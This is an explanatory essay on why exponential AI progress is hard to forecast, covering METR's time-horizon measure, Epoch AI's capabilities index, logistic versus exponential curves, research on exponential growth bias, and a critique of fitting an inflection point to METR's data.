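# Why the Pace of Exponential AI Progress Is Hard to Judge in Advance, and What This Does to Timing and Coordination

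## What does it mean to call AI progress exponential?

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. Several measures of artificial intelligence (AI) have grown roughly this way for years, including the computing power used to train the leading systems and the length of the software tasks those systems can finish. This matters outside the laboratories because people have to make decisions based on how far they expect AI to have advanced by the time those decisions take effect. A company orders chips and electricity years before it uses them. A government needs time to pass a law, and rival developers who want a slower pace have to agree on it before it is needed.

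In everyday talk, people often speak of AI itself as growing, without saying what they are measuring. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) begins with the statement that AI "is advancing exponentially". Whether that is true, or even means anything definite, depends on which measure one plots.

### The curves

If a quantity starts at a and doubles every T months, then after t months it stands at

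y = a·2^(t/T)

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every 7 months reaches 2 after 7 months, 4 after 14, 8 after 21 and 1,024 after 70. If the doubling time is T months, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year. A difference of a few months in doubling time makes a large difference to the quantity after a few years.

| Doubling time | Factor in one year | Factor in three years |
|---|---|---|
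| 24 months (Moore's law, for transistors on a chip) | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 |
| 7 months | 3.3 | 35 |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 150 |
| 4 months | 8 | 510 |
| 3.6 months | 10 | 1,000 |

Charts of exponential growth usually have a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth makes a straight line on this scale, and the slope of the line depends only on the doubling time. An error that multiplies every value by the same factor moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

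Growth is superexponential when the doubling time gets shorter. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before: 12 months, then 9, then 6.75. On a logarithmic scale, the line bends upward. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 48 months in total, so the formula reaches infinity after four years. No real quantity can do that, so the formula must stop describing the growth before then.

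An S-curve, or sigmoid, starts out exponential, slows and levels off. The standard case is the logistic curve:

y = L/(1+e^(-k(t-t0)))

Here L is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens, and k sets how fast it climbs. The time t0 is the inflection point, when the curve stops steepening, which on a logistic curve happens at half the ceiling. Long before t0, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, so growth is almost exactly exponential, with a doubling time of 0.69/k. With a ceiling of 100, an inflection point at year 10 and an early doubling time of one year, the curve starts at about 0.1 and reaches about 0.2 after one year, 3 after five years, 20 after eight, 50 after ten, 80 after twelve and 97 after fifteen. For the first five years, it very nearly doubles every year.

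### What is growing

Inputs are the money, staff, chips and, above all, training compute that developers put into AI. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. O'Neill and colleagues report that the training compute of the leading models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024, or grew four- to fivefold a year. Inputs are the easiest thing to count, since dollars and operations have natural units and a true zero, but counting them doesn't show how much ability they produced.

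Capability measures are attempts to fill that gap. The simplest is a percentage score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. People arguing about pace also often cite two more elaborate measures, the time horizon from the research nonprofit METR and the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI. Ability has no natural unit, so somebody had to construct one for each measure.

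Effects are the results of AI use in the world, such as revenue, the number of users, or the work that AI takes over. They need not grow at the same rate as capability. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, observe that models keep saturating new benchmarks while the economic impact of AI seems to grow more slowly. They attribute this partly to the benchmarks, because most contain only tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. They also tried models on their office's ordinary work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the best two scored 65% on average. A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the top two on Epoch AI's index, and none met the standard the organisation sets for employees. One small research organisation's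 tasks are weak evidence about the size of the gap across the economy, but they show that a model can lead the index and still fall short at a job.

### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, which expresses what a model can do in units of human working time.

The study began with 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Rewriting part of a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster takes eight hours.

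The researchers then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of experience on average and made over 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in all. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 of the tasks, the researchers had no human timings and estimated the length themselves.

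Next, each AI model tried each task about eight times, and the researchers marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model they fitted a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1/(1+e^(-β(log h - log t)))

In this formula t is the human time for the task, while the fit determines h and β. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is exactly one half. So h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. (The S-curve here runs over task length. It has nothing to do with how progress behaves over the years.)

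OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, had an estimated h of about 110 minutes, compared with two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019. Horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than h. If the factor for o3 is five, its fitted curve gives it an 80% chance of success on 22-minute tasks, 50% on 110-minute tasks and 20% on tasks of about nine hours.

The last step was to plot each model's horizon, on a logarithmic scale, against its release date and fit a straight line. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates play no part in computing the horizons, so the exponential trend is an empirical finding rather than a product of the method. Their statistical critique does not refute the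 trend.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works on its own. On tasks it can do, the model usually finishes several times faster. It succeeds on about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks overall, but its chances vary from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, and an experienced employee would need less time. The figure also applies only to this kind of task. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders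 of magnitude.

The slope of METR's time horizon trend seems much more reliable than its level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human timings included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying every horizon by the same factor moves the line up or down without changing its slope. At a seven-month doubling time, an error of that size would mean reaching any given horizon about eight months earlier or later. The slope itself could be off if the people who attempted the harder tasks were also the stronger workers, a possibility that remains untested.

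METR also warns that its current tasks give unreliable figures for time horizons above 16 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR researcher Cotra (2026), mentions an estimate of about 12 hours for one model, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra also doubts that the concept of a time horizon still applies at much greater lengths. People can't usefully split up the debugging of one failing test, but they can usually split up a month-long project, and METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. If most year-long projects are really bundles of shorter ones, a model that reliably handles two-week tasks might already manage them, and the horizon would no longer measure anything. Cotra thinks splitting projects up this way probably will not fully work, though it might for a surprisingly large class of software projects. By November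 2026, METR was describing the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure" in its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

### How Epoch AI builds its index

A single benchmark covers a narrow band of ability. Weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones near 100%, so it can rank only the models in between, and new models outgrow it within years or even months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out a way to join many benchmarks into one long scale. They assume that a model m has a capability C, that a benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and that the score follows

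score = 1/(1+e^(-α(C - D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. Ho and colleagues found the values of C, D and α that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. If one was tested on an easy benchmark and the other on a hard one, a third model tested on both connects them.

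The method fixes only relative positions, so the units and the zero point are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets them by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test and notes that the index has no maximum.

A single number for ability is a simplification, and the ranking of the leading models depends on which tests go into it. In Lee's breakdown, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the full index, 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone, and 164 on software engineering alone, where its rival Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

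### One course of progress, several shapes

Ho and colleagues also left dates out of their model. When they plotted the best AI models' capabilities over time on an ordinary scale, they got a straight line, meaning that capabilities grew by the same amount each year rather than exponentially. Yet they studied mostly the same AI models as METR, over much of the same period.

The two findings agree. Ho and colleagues found that the capability score rises linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85), so equal steps in the score correspond to equal multiples of the horizon. Their fitted slope implies that the horizon grew about 7.6-fold a year, doubling roughly every four months, though they round this to five months in their main text. Epoch AI says that when its published index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon.

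That rule is enough for a worked example. Imagine that the best model gains exactly 10 index points every year, starting at 130, and take GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes as the value at 150. Epoch AI also publishes the difficulty and slope of two real benchmarks, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, which happen to be equally difficult but have different slopes. The formulas then give roughly these values:

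| Year | Index | 50% time horizon | Score on ARC-AGI | Score on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 9 minutes | 4% | 23% |
| 1 | 140 | 34 minutes | 25% | 39% |
| 2 | 150 | 2.3 hours | 72% | 59% |
| 3 | 160 | 9 hours | 95% | 76% |
| 4 | 170 | 37 hours | 99% | 88% |

Every row describes the same imaginary model. Its index score rises steadily, while its time horizon quadruples every year. Its WeirdML score climbs gently. Its ARC-AGI score jumps 47 percentage points in the second year and then seems to stall because the test has no harder problems left.

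Claims that AI is becoming so many times "more capable" therefore need care. O'Neill and colleagues conclude from the seven-month doubling of the time horizon that AI systems are becoming over three times more capable each year, and would be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. The trend supports only the claim that the tasks would be over 1,000 times as long. A thousandfold increase is ten doublings, or about 50 points on the index by Epoch AI's rule. Hardly anyone would describe a move from 150 to 200 as becoming a thousand times as capable. Because the index's zero is arbitrary, its scores can't show how many times as capable one system is as another.

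There is a strong case for preferring the time horizon to the other scales, because it is measured in hours of skilled work, which mean something to an employer, unlike index points. But multiplying the human time a task takes by a given factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty for a machine. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data, which by then covered 228 tasks and 26 models, without assuming that it does. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. They add that difficulty could level off again, or rise more steeply, for tasks longer than those in the current data.

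METR's chart does show exponential growth, but in a particular quantity, the human working time of self-contained software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% chance of success. This time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. People can check, extend or disprove a claim that AI is growing exponentially only if it names a measure like this one.

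## Why does steady growth look slow and then sudden?

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has described exponential growth in similar terms several times. He told Bloomberg at Davos in January 2026 that it "looks like it's going very, very slowly", speeds up a little and then "just zooms past you" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Country of geniuses in a data center*, 2026). Stellar Moments' summary of the interview, *Dario Amodei on the Exponential That's About to Zoom Past Us* (2026), adds that he thought the rapid phase was a year or two away and that AI's cognitive ability doubles every 4 to 12 months, depending on the measure. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that technological progress always looks "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", though it is a single smooth curve. He was arguing that the arrival of superhuman AI would feel manageable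 to people living through it. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, likes to quote her colleagues' saying, "The exponential continues until it doesn't." The Decoder's *Anthropic President Daniela Amodei says "the exponential continues until it doesn't"* reports that the pace had continued each year despite the team's belief that it couldn't.

All three sell AI and gain when people expect it to become far more powerful soon, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion. But anyone can check their description of the pattern with arithmetic, and most of it is correct.

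Dario Amodei has given different impressions of whether the pace of AI progress surprised him. In February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two here and there", and that he was most surprised by how few people had noticed. Later that year, in the Bloomberg interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said the smooth line on the graph had not surprised him but the events had, because they came with so much more detail than the line. In September he called for a slowdown in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). The network labelled one clip of that interview as Amodei saying that he didn't appreciate how fast AI would progress, though this is CBS's wording and may be blunter than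 his own.

The two remarks also conflict less than they seem to. If something doubles every six months, a forecast that is off by one year is off by a factor of four in quantity, and one that is off by two years is off by a factor of 16. A forecaster can get the curve right to within "a year or two" and still be badly wrong about what will exist on a particular date.

### An exponential has no steep part

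People often talk about the knee of an exponential curve, the place where growth supposedly takes off. There isn't one. Take a quantity that doubles every T months and look at it s months later:

2^((t+s)/T) = 2^(s/T) · 2^(t/T)

The first factor on the right doesn't depend on t, so the later stretch of the curve is the earlier stretch with every value multiplied by the same number. If you shrink the vertical axis by that number, the later stretch looks identical to the earlier one.

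The point where exponential growth seems to take off depends on the chart's scales. The curve bends most sharply where its slope on the page is 1/√2, an angle of about 35 degrees, and that slope depends on how much time and growth the chart covers. On a square chart of ten yearly doublings, the sharpest bend falls between years 6 and 7, so someone who drew the chart in year 10 would say that growth took off in year 6 or 7. If the same growth continues to year 20 and is plotted on a square of the same size, the bend moves to between years 15 and 16. The old bend now sits at about a ten-thousandth of the chart's height, deep in the part that looks flat, and someone drawing this chart would say that nothing much happened until year 15.

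Altman's remark that progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose today's level is 1 and the level doubles every six months. Two years ago it was 1/16, and two years from now it will be 16. The curve rose by 15/16 over the past two years and will rise by 15 over the next two, which is sixteen times as much. The same ratio held five years ago and will hold in five years if the doubling continues. Altman also offers a psychological reason why the past looks flat, which is that people get used to progress and "wonders become routine, and then table stakes." That may well be right, but the curve would look flat in hindsight even if people didn't get used to progress.

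Steady exponential growth does not by itself support claims that a special moment has arrived. Amodei said in January 2026 that we were "on the precipice". Altman wrote in 2025 that we were already "past the event horizon", and said on a podcast in July 2026 that we are now in the singularity. Riemer and Peter (2026) reject that claim in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. The futurist Ray Kurzweil helped popularise the word in a 2005 book that predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). In mathematics, a singularity can be a point where a quantity becomes infinite, as it does after 48 months in the superexponential formula in the previous section. An ordinary exponential is finite at every date and grows at the same rate throughout, so dates on it differ only in the level reached. Anyone who says that now is different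 therefore needs evidence beyond the curve itself, either that it has reached a level that matters for some outside reason or that the growth rate has changed.

### The pond

Steady growth can feel sudden when what matters is reaching a certain level, as in an old riddle that *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows and colleagues, 1972) made famous. A plant on a pond doubles the area it covers every day and will cover the whole pond on day 30. It covers about 0.1% of the pond on day 20, about 3% on day 25, and half on day 29.

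On day 25, the owner of the pond sees that nearly 97% of the water is still open and that the plant has gained about 1.6% of the pond since the day before. If the plant kept adding 1.6% a day, it would take another 62 days to cover the pond. It will take only five, because the plant doubles in size every day, as it has from the start.

For any exponential, the time left until a threshold depends only on the share already reached, f, and the doubling time:

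time left = T · log₂(1/f)

| Share of the threshold reached | Time left, doubling every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 years | 5 years | 3.3 years |
| 1% | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 6.25% (one sixteenth) | 4 years | 2 years | 16 months |
| 25% | 2 years | 1 year | 8 months |
| 50% | 1 year | 6 months | 4 months |

Amodei gave the figure in the third row in a July 2025 interview on the *Big Technology* podcast (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025). With a doubling every six months, he said, something still two years off "looks like it's only one-sixteenth of the way there". Most observers at that stage would reasonably call it a long way off.

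Amodei's example was Anthropic's revenue, which grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023 and to $1 billion in 2024, and had reached about $4.5 billion by the time of the interview. Two more years of tenfold growth would take it to $450 billion, though he stressed that this was not a prediction. A company growing tenfold a year takes only two years to go from $100 million in revenue, which the software industry would hardly notice, to a conspicuous $10 billion. By June 2026 Anthropic had also overtaken its rivals in revenue, a threshold that was itself moving. Amodei told Bloomberg that he had watched the trend for some time and had expected this to happen around then.

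"One-sixteenth of the way there" makes sense for dollars and for METR's time horizon, but not for Epoch AI's index, where four doublings of the horizon add only about 20 points. A model that scores 130 when the target is 150 seems much further along than 6%. People who followed the index would be much less surprised, because it climbs steadily, but they would still have to know what happens at 150.

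The pond has one threshold, and AI has a great many. Suppose the 50% time horizon doubles every six months and stands at one hour. It reaches a working day of eight hours after 18 months, a working week of 40 hours after 32 months and a working month of 167 hours after 44 months. People whose work comes in hour-long pieces will notice AI now, while people who work on month-long projects may see little that concerns them for three years and then a lot of change in the fourth. Both groups are looking at the same curve. (This is a cartoon, since a 50% chance of success on a kind of task is a long way from doing the job.)

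When growth is exponential, even a large error in estimating a threshold changes the date of reaching it by relatively little. With a six-month doubling time, if the level needed to replace some kind of worker is ten times as high as everyone assumed, AI reaches it about 20 months late. If the level is a hundred times as high, the delay is about 40 months. This gives some support to Amodei's January 2026 essay. As quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), *The Adolescence of Technology* argues that if the exponential continues, AI can only be a few years from being better than humans "at essentially everything". That conclusion can hold even if the required level has been greatly underestimated, but it depends on growth not ending early, and the essay acknowledges that continued growth "is not certain".

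Growth also looks slow to outsiders because they mostly see its effects, which come late. Dario Amodei described two exponentials to Patel, one for what models can do and a later one for their spread through the economy, where a large company has to get a tool past its lawyers and security team before anyone may use it. Daniela Amodei likewise blames slow procurement and the difficulty of changing how people work. According to Stellar Moments, Dario Amodei put current capability at about ten times what businesses can deploy. If that figure is roughly right and capability doubles every six months, someone who judges AI by its use in offices is seeing the capability of 20 months ago. The figure is a rough guess by a seller with a motive to say that the product is better than its results, and Epoch AI's tests on its own office work suggest that the models' own limits explain some of the gap.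 But a delay of any length lowers the visible curve without making it less steep on a logarithmic scale.

### Speed-ups that are not speed-ups

When AI seems to advance suddenly, there are three possible explanations, and only one of them should change estimates of the growth rate.

In the pond example, steady growth crosses a threshold. The measured quantity follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale throughout, but what people can do with it, or how many of them care, changes suddenly.

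The S-shape of a percentage score can produce a jump even without an outside threshold. The imaginary model in the previous section improved steadily, yet its yearly ARC-AGI scores were 4%, 25%, 72% and 95%. Converting each score into odds, the ratio of successes to failures, removes the apparent jump. The odds go from 1 to 24 in the first year to 1 to 3, then 2.6 to 1, then 19 to 1, rising about seven- to eightfold every year.

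Real scores can be misread in the same way. On the *Big Technology* podcast, Amodei supported his claim that "the exponential is continuing" partly with SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, on which scores had risen from about 3% to between 72% and 80% in around 18 months. The score itself can't keep growing exponentially, because growing by the same factor again would take it above 1,700%. However much the models improved over the next 18 months, the score could rise by at most 28 points, which a casual reader might mistake for a slowdown. Amodei complains in *The Adolescence of Technology* that public opinion swings every few months between declaring that AI has hit a wall and hailing some breakthrough, while the underlying ability climbs smoothly. Percentage scores account for a good part of these swings, and I suspect for most of them among people who follow benchmark charts.

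A real rise in the growth rate, which makes growth superexponential, is different from both. Anthropic's revenue is an example. Tenfold growth in a year is about 1.8-fold growth each quarter. Amodei told Bloomberg that revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, which would be more than 80-fold growth in a year if it continued (he didn't expect it to). A threshold or a percentage scale can't explain that, because revenue has no pass mark or maximum. Altman expects something similar for AI research. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he calls the use of AI tools to build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and says that doing ten years of research in one would obviously change the rate of progress. That doesn't fit well with the post's image of one smooth exponential, since a growth rate that keeps rising makes a steeper curve than an exponential. METR and Epoch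 AI have both found signs that capabilities have grown faster in recent years than before.

An apparent jump in AI progress should move all later forecast dates closer only if the growth rate has actually risen. If steady growth has crossed a threshold, the next threshold is still as far away as it always was. A jump in a percentage score mainly shows that the benchmark can't measure much further progress.

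### How badly people judge compounding

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people underestimate exponential growth even when the numbers are in front of them. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed participants short series of numbers, or graphs of them, and asked them to guess a later value intuitively. A series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 multiplies by about 2.7 at each step, so five steps later it reaches roughly 22,000. Often, two thirds of the participants guessed less than a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved the guesses.

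Wagenaar and Sagaria could describe people's answers well with two numbers. People acted as if the exponent were smaller than it was, then partly made up for this by multiplying the result by a constant. Without that correction, someone who halved the exponent in the series above would predict about 1,800 instead of 22,000, or 8% of the right answer. The error was larger when growth was faster and when the researchers added a constant to every value. Adding 100 to the same series, for example, gives 103, 107, 120, 155, 248, which looks like gentle growth with a jump at the end. Something similar may happen whenever a small, fast-growing quantity is part of a large, stable total, as AI's contribution to the economy is at first.

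*The Pond-and-Duckweed Problem* (1979), by Wagenaar and Han Timmers, reports three experiments in which participants watched a simulated growth process on a screen instead of reading a table of numbers. They still underestimated the growth, which suggests that such errors are not just failures of mental arithmetic.

In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found the bias in a 1983 survey of American consumers. The survey asked people to imagine buying $1,000 worth of furniture and paying for it in 12 monthly instalments. Respondents estimated the total they would repay, and then the interest rate that implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 might say 20%, but the true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower pays back part of the loan each month and so owes the full $1,000 only at the start. About 98% of respondents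 gave too low a rate. Those who were further off also borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman accounted for many other differences between households. This correlation could be due to something they didn't measure, but it suggests that the bias matters outside the laboratory.

The COVID-19 pandemic then let researchers study how people perceived real growth that affected everyone. Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast ran three studies in the United States in late March 2020, when cases were multiplying and the argument for acting early depended on people understanding how fast. In the first, participants perceived the spread of the virus as roughly linear, conservatives more so than liberals. In the other two, the researchers instructed some participants to avoid this mistake. Those participants gave higher estimates of the virus's growth and supported social distancing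 more.

This is more encouraging than the 1975 result, in which explanations had no effect. The two results don't directly contradict each other, since raising people's estimates is easier than making them accurate, and an instruction to avoid a specific error may work better than a general lesson about exponentials. Anyone who can use a calculator has a simpler remedy, which is to count the doublings instead of guessing.

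Not every underestimate of AI progress comes from misunderstanding compounding. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) attributes the repeated underestimation of AI progress to "exponential blindness". Its example is a preprint by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, who argued that METR's trend was really an S-curve about to flatten. On the same day OpenAI and Anthropic released models that kept to the trend. But unlike Wagenaar's participants, the researchers understood compounding and thought it would stop, so a lesson on doubling would not have helped them.

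Participants in these experiments didn't have to guess whether the growth would continue. The correct answer to a series of numbers assumed that the pattern continued, the loan had fixed terms, and the pond riddle specifies that the plant keeps doubling until it reaches the bank. This assumption may exaggerate the bias in some of the experiments. A participant who answers 2,000 when a pollution index is heading for 22,000 might be bad at multiplication, or might reasonably suspect that no real index would grow like that. The loan question doesn't have this weakness, so it is clearer evidence that people get compounding wrong.

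The experiments show only that someone who accepts that AI will keep doubling every six months is still likely to underestimate where it will be in three years, which is 64 times its present level. They are not evidence that the doubling will continue. Even Amodei, who understands exponential growth well, said in the same July 2025 interview that there was a 20% or 25% chance that models would stop improving at some point in the next two years.

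## Why can early data not tell an exponential from an S-curve?

No quantity can keep doubling for ever. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, and training runs that kept growing fivefold a year would eventually need more electricity than the world generates. Most people who argue about AI progress accept that its exponential curves will turn out to be S-curves, but they disagree about when the curves will bend and how high they will be by then. Fitting both kinds of curve to early data does little to settle this, because the two hardly differ until the bend is near, as a few lines of algebra show.

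### How far an S-curve falls behind

A logistic curve follows the equation

dy/dt = k·y·(1 - y/L)

Here y is the current level, L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. The term in brackets slows growth as y approaches L. When y is a thousandth of the ceiling, the term is 0.999 and growth is almost purely exponential. When y reaches half the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen to half of k.

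Let E be the exponential that the curve would have followed without the brake. Solving the equation gives

y = E/(1 + E/L)

and rearranging gives

(E - y)/E = y/L

The left side is the fraction by which the S-curve falls below the exponential, and the right side is the fraction of its ceiling that the S-curve has reached. A curve at 3% of its ceiling is therefore 3% below the exponential, and a curve at half its ceiling is 50% below. The table compares three quantities that all start at about 1 and initially double at the same pace.

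| Early doubling times elapsed | No ceiling | Ceiling of 100,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 128 | 113 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,014 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 3,935 | 804 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 24,681 | 970 |

After five doubling times, the S-curve with the lowest ceiling is halfway in time to its inflection point but still only 3% below the exponential.

How early anyone can see the bend depends on how accurately they can measure. Someone who can detect a 10% shortfall from the exponential could notice it about three doublings before the inflection point, which is 19 months if the doubling time is six months. If their measurements are uncertain by a factor of two, they get no warning, because the S-curve doesn't drop to half the exponential until the inflection point.

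AI measurements are often about that uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. The new set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them.

An error that affects all the horizons equally doesn't hide a bend, and averaging over many models makes a fall in the growth rate easier to detect. But the growth rate falls as gradually as the shortfall in the level develops. When the horizon reaches a tenth of its ceiling, a doubling time of 207 days has lengthened to 230 days, which is still inside the 95% confidence interval that Kwa and colleagues gave for their whole six-year trend.

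Early data can rule out low ceilings. If a logistic curve is still within 10% of a pure exponential, its ceiling must be at least ten times the present level, but it could also be ten thousand times that level. Each doubling of the ceiling delays the inflection point by one doubling time, so the inflection points for those two ceilings are about ten doubling times apart, or five years if the doubling time is six months.

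### Why fitted ceilings jump about

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) points out that three perfectly accurate readings are, in principle, enough to determine a logistic curve. The curve with a ceiling of 1,000 shows how accurate they would have to be. After three, four and five doubling times, it stands at 7.94, 15.75 and 31.01. A logistic curve through those three numbers has a ceiling of 1,034, close to the true 1,000. If the numbers are rounded to 8, 16 and 31, the ceiling drops to 256. If the last reading is 32 instead of 31, there is no ceiling, because 8, 16, 32 is an exponential.

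Other S-curves can be even harder to predict from early data than a logistic curve. In a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls linearly as the level rises, but real growth need not slow that way. Sandberg and colleagues construct S-curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling and then slow. Before that point, even an infinite number of perfect measurements could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. They also simulate two epidemics in a population divided into a small group and a large one, with different immunity and incubation periods in each. The case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply. New products can behave similarly, because the first buyers are often unlike everyone else, so their purchases are a poor guide to how many others will buy.

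Forecasters who fit S-curves to early data also tend to place the inflection point too early and the ceiling too low. In another simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues refitted a logistic curve as each new batch of cases came in. Until the real inflection point arrived, the fitted one kept landing close to the date of the forecast. Because a logistic curve's inflection point is at half its ceiling, early estimates of the ceiling likewise tend towards twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound in most cases.

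Their main remedy is to use knowledge of the process besides the data points. An epidemic, for instance, can't infect more people than there are, so its ceiling is at most the size of the population. They tested this 500 times, each time drawing five noisy points from the early part of a curve with a ceiling of 1 and estimating the ceiling from them. The average estimate was 0.88 when they had to estimate the growth rate too, and 1.04 when they already knew it. This is weaker support than it seems, because they had assumed beforehand that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2. That range is centred on the right answer, and nobody has one like it for AI.

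### A bend in METR's data?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) tried to find the inflection point in AI capabilities in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, the University of Pennsylvania preprint that new models overtook on the day it came out. They used METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had reported that a logistic fit put the inflection point far in the future. When Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the newer data, the inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, a date already past.

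They also proposed a reason for a bend. Since OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, developers have trained models to reason through a problem step by step before they answer. Ge and colleagues treat this as a separate technology that multiplies the abilities of the underlying model:

time horizon = c₁ · base · (1 + c₂ · reasoning)

The base and reasoning terms each follow their own logistic curve, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. If reasoning starts growing quickly just as the base levels off, the product can still look exponential even though neither term is. The paper proves a general version for any number of technologies with evenly spaced inflection points. Their product grows exponentially at first, then by a shrinking factor as one technology after another levels off, and stops growing soon after the last inflection point.

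In their fit, the base reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning would reach its own on 6 June 2026. The projected time horizon stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flattens unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

Their measure of fit was the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the curve and METR's estimates.

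| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 |

The single logistic curve seems to fit much better than the exponential, but this is almost no evidence of a bend in the trend. A logistic curve with a very distant ceiling is practically an exponential, so if both are fitted by the same criterion, the best logistic curve will always match the data at least as well as the best exponential, even when the true trend is exponential.

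The fitting criterion also matters a great deal. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so missing by 10% counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their single curve to the horizons themselves. On that scale, missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10% counts about 2,000 times as much as an 18-second error on GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds. A handful of recent models therefore determine nearly all of the curve. In the last row of the table, a product of two exponential terms scored eight times worse than METR's exponential, even though it can imitate that exponential as closely as one likes if c₂ is tiny. The difference must come from the fitting, not from the shapes of the curves.

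Ge and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that the comparison is unfair, that they tested every curve on the same data they had fitted it to, and that the data alone can't rule out either view. Their stated aim was to show that forecasts of continued exponential growth are fragile, and the algebra supports that narrower point.

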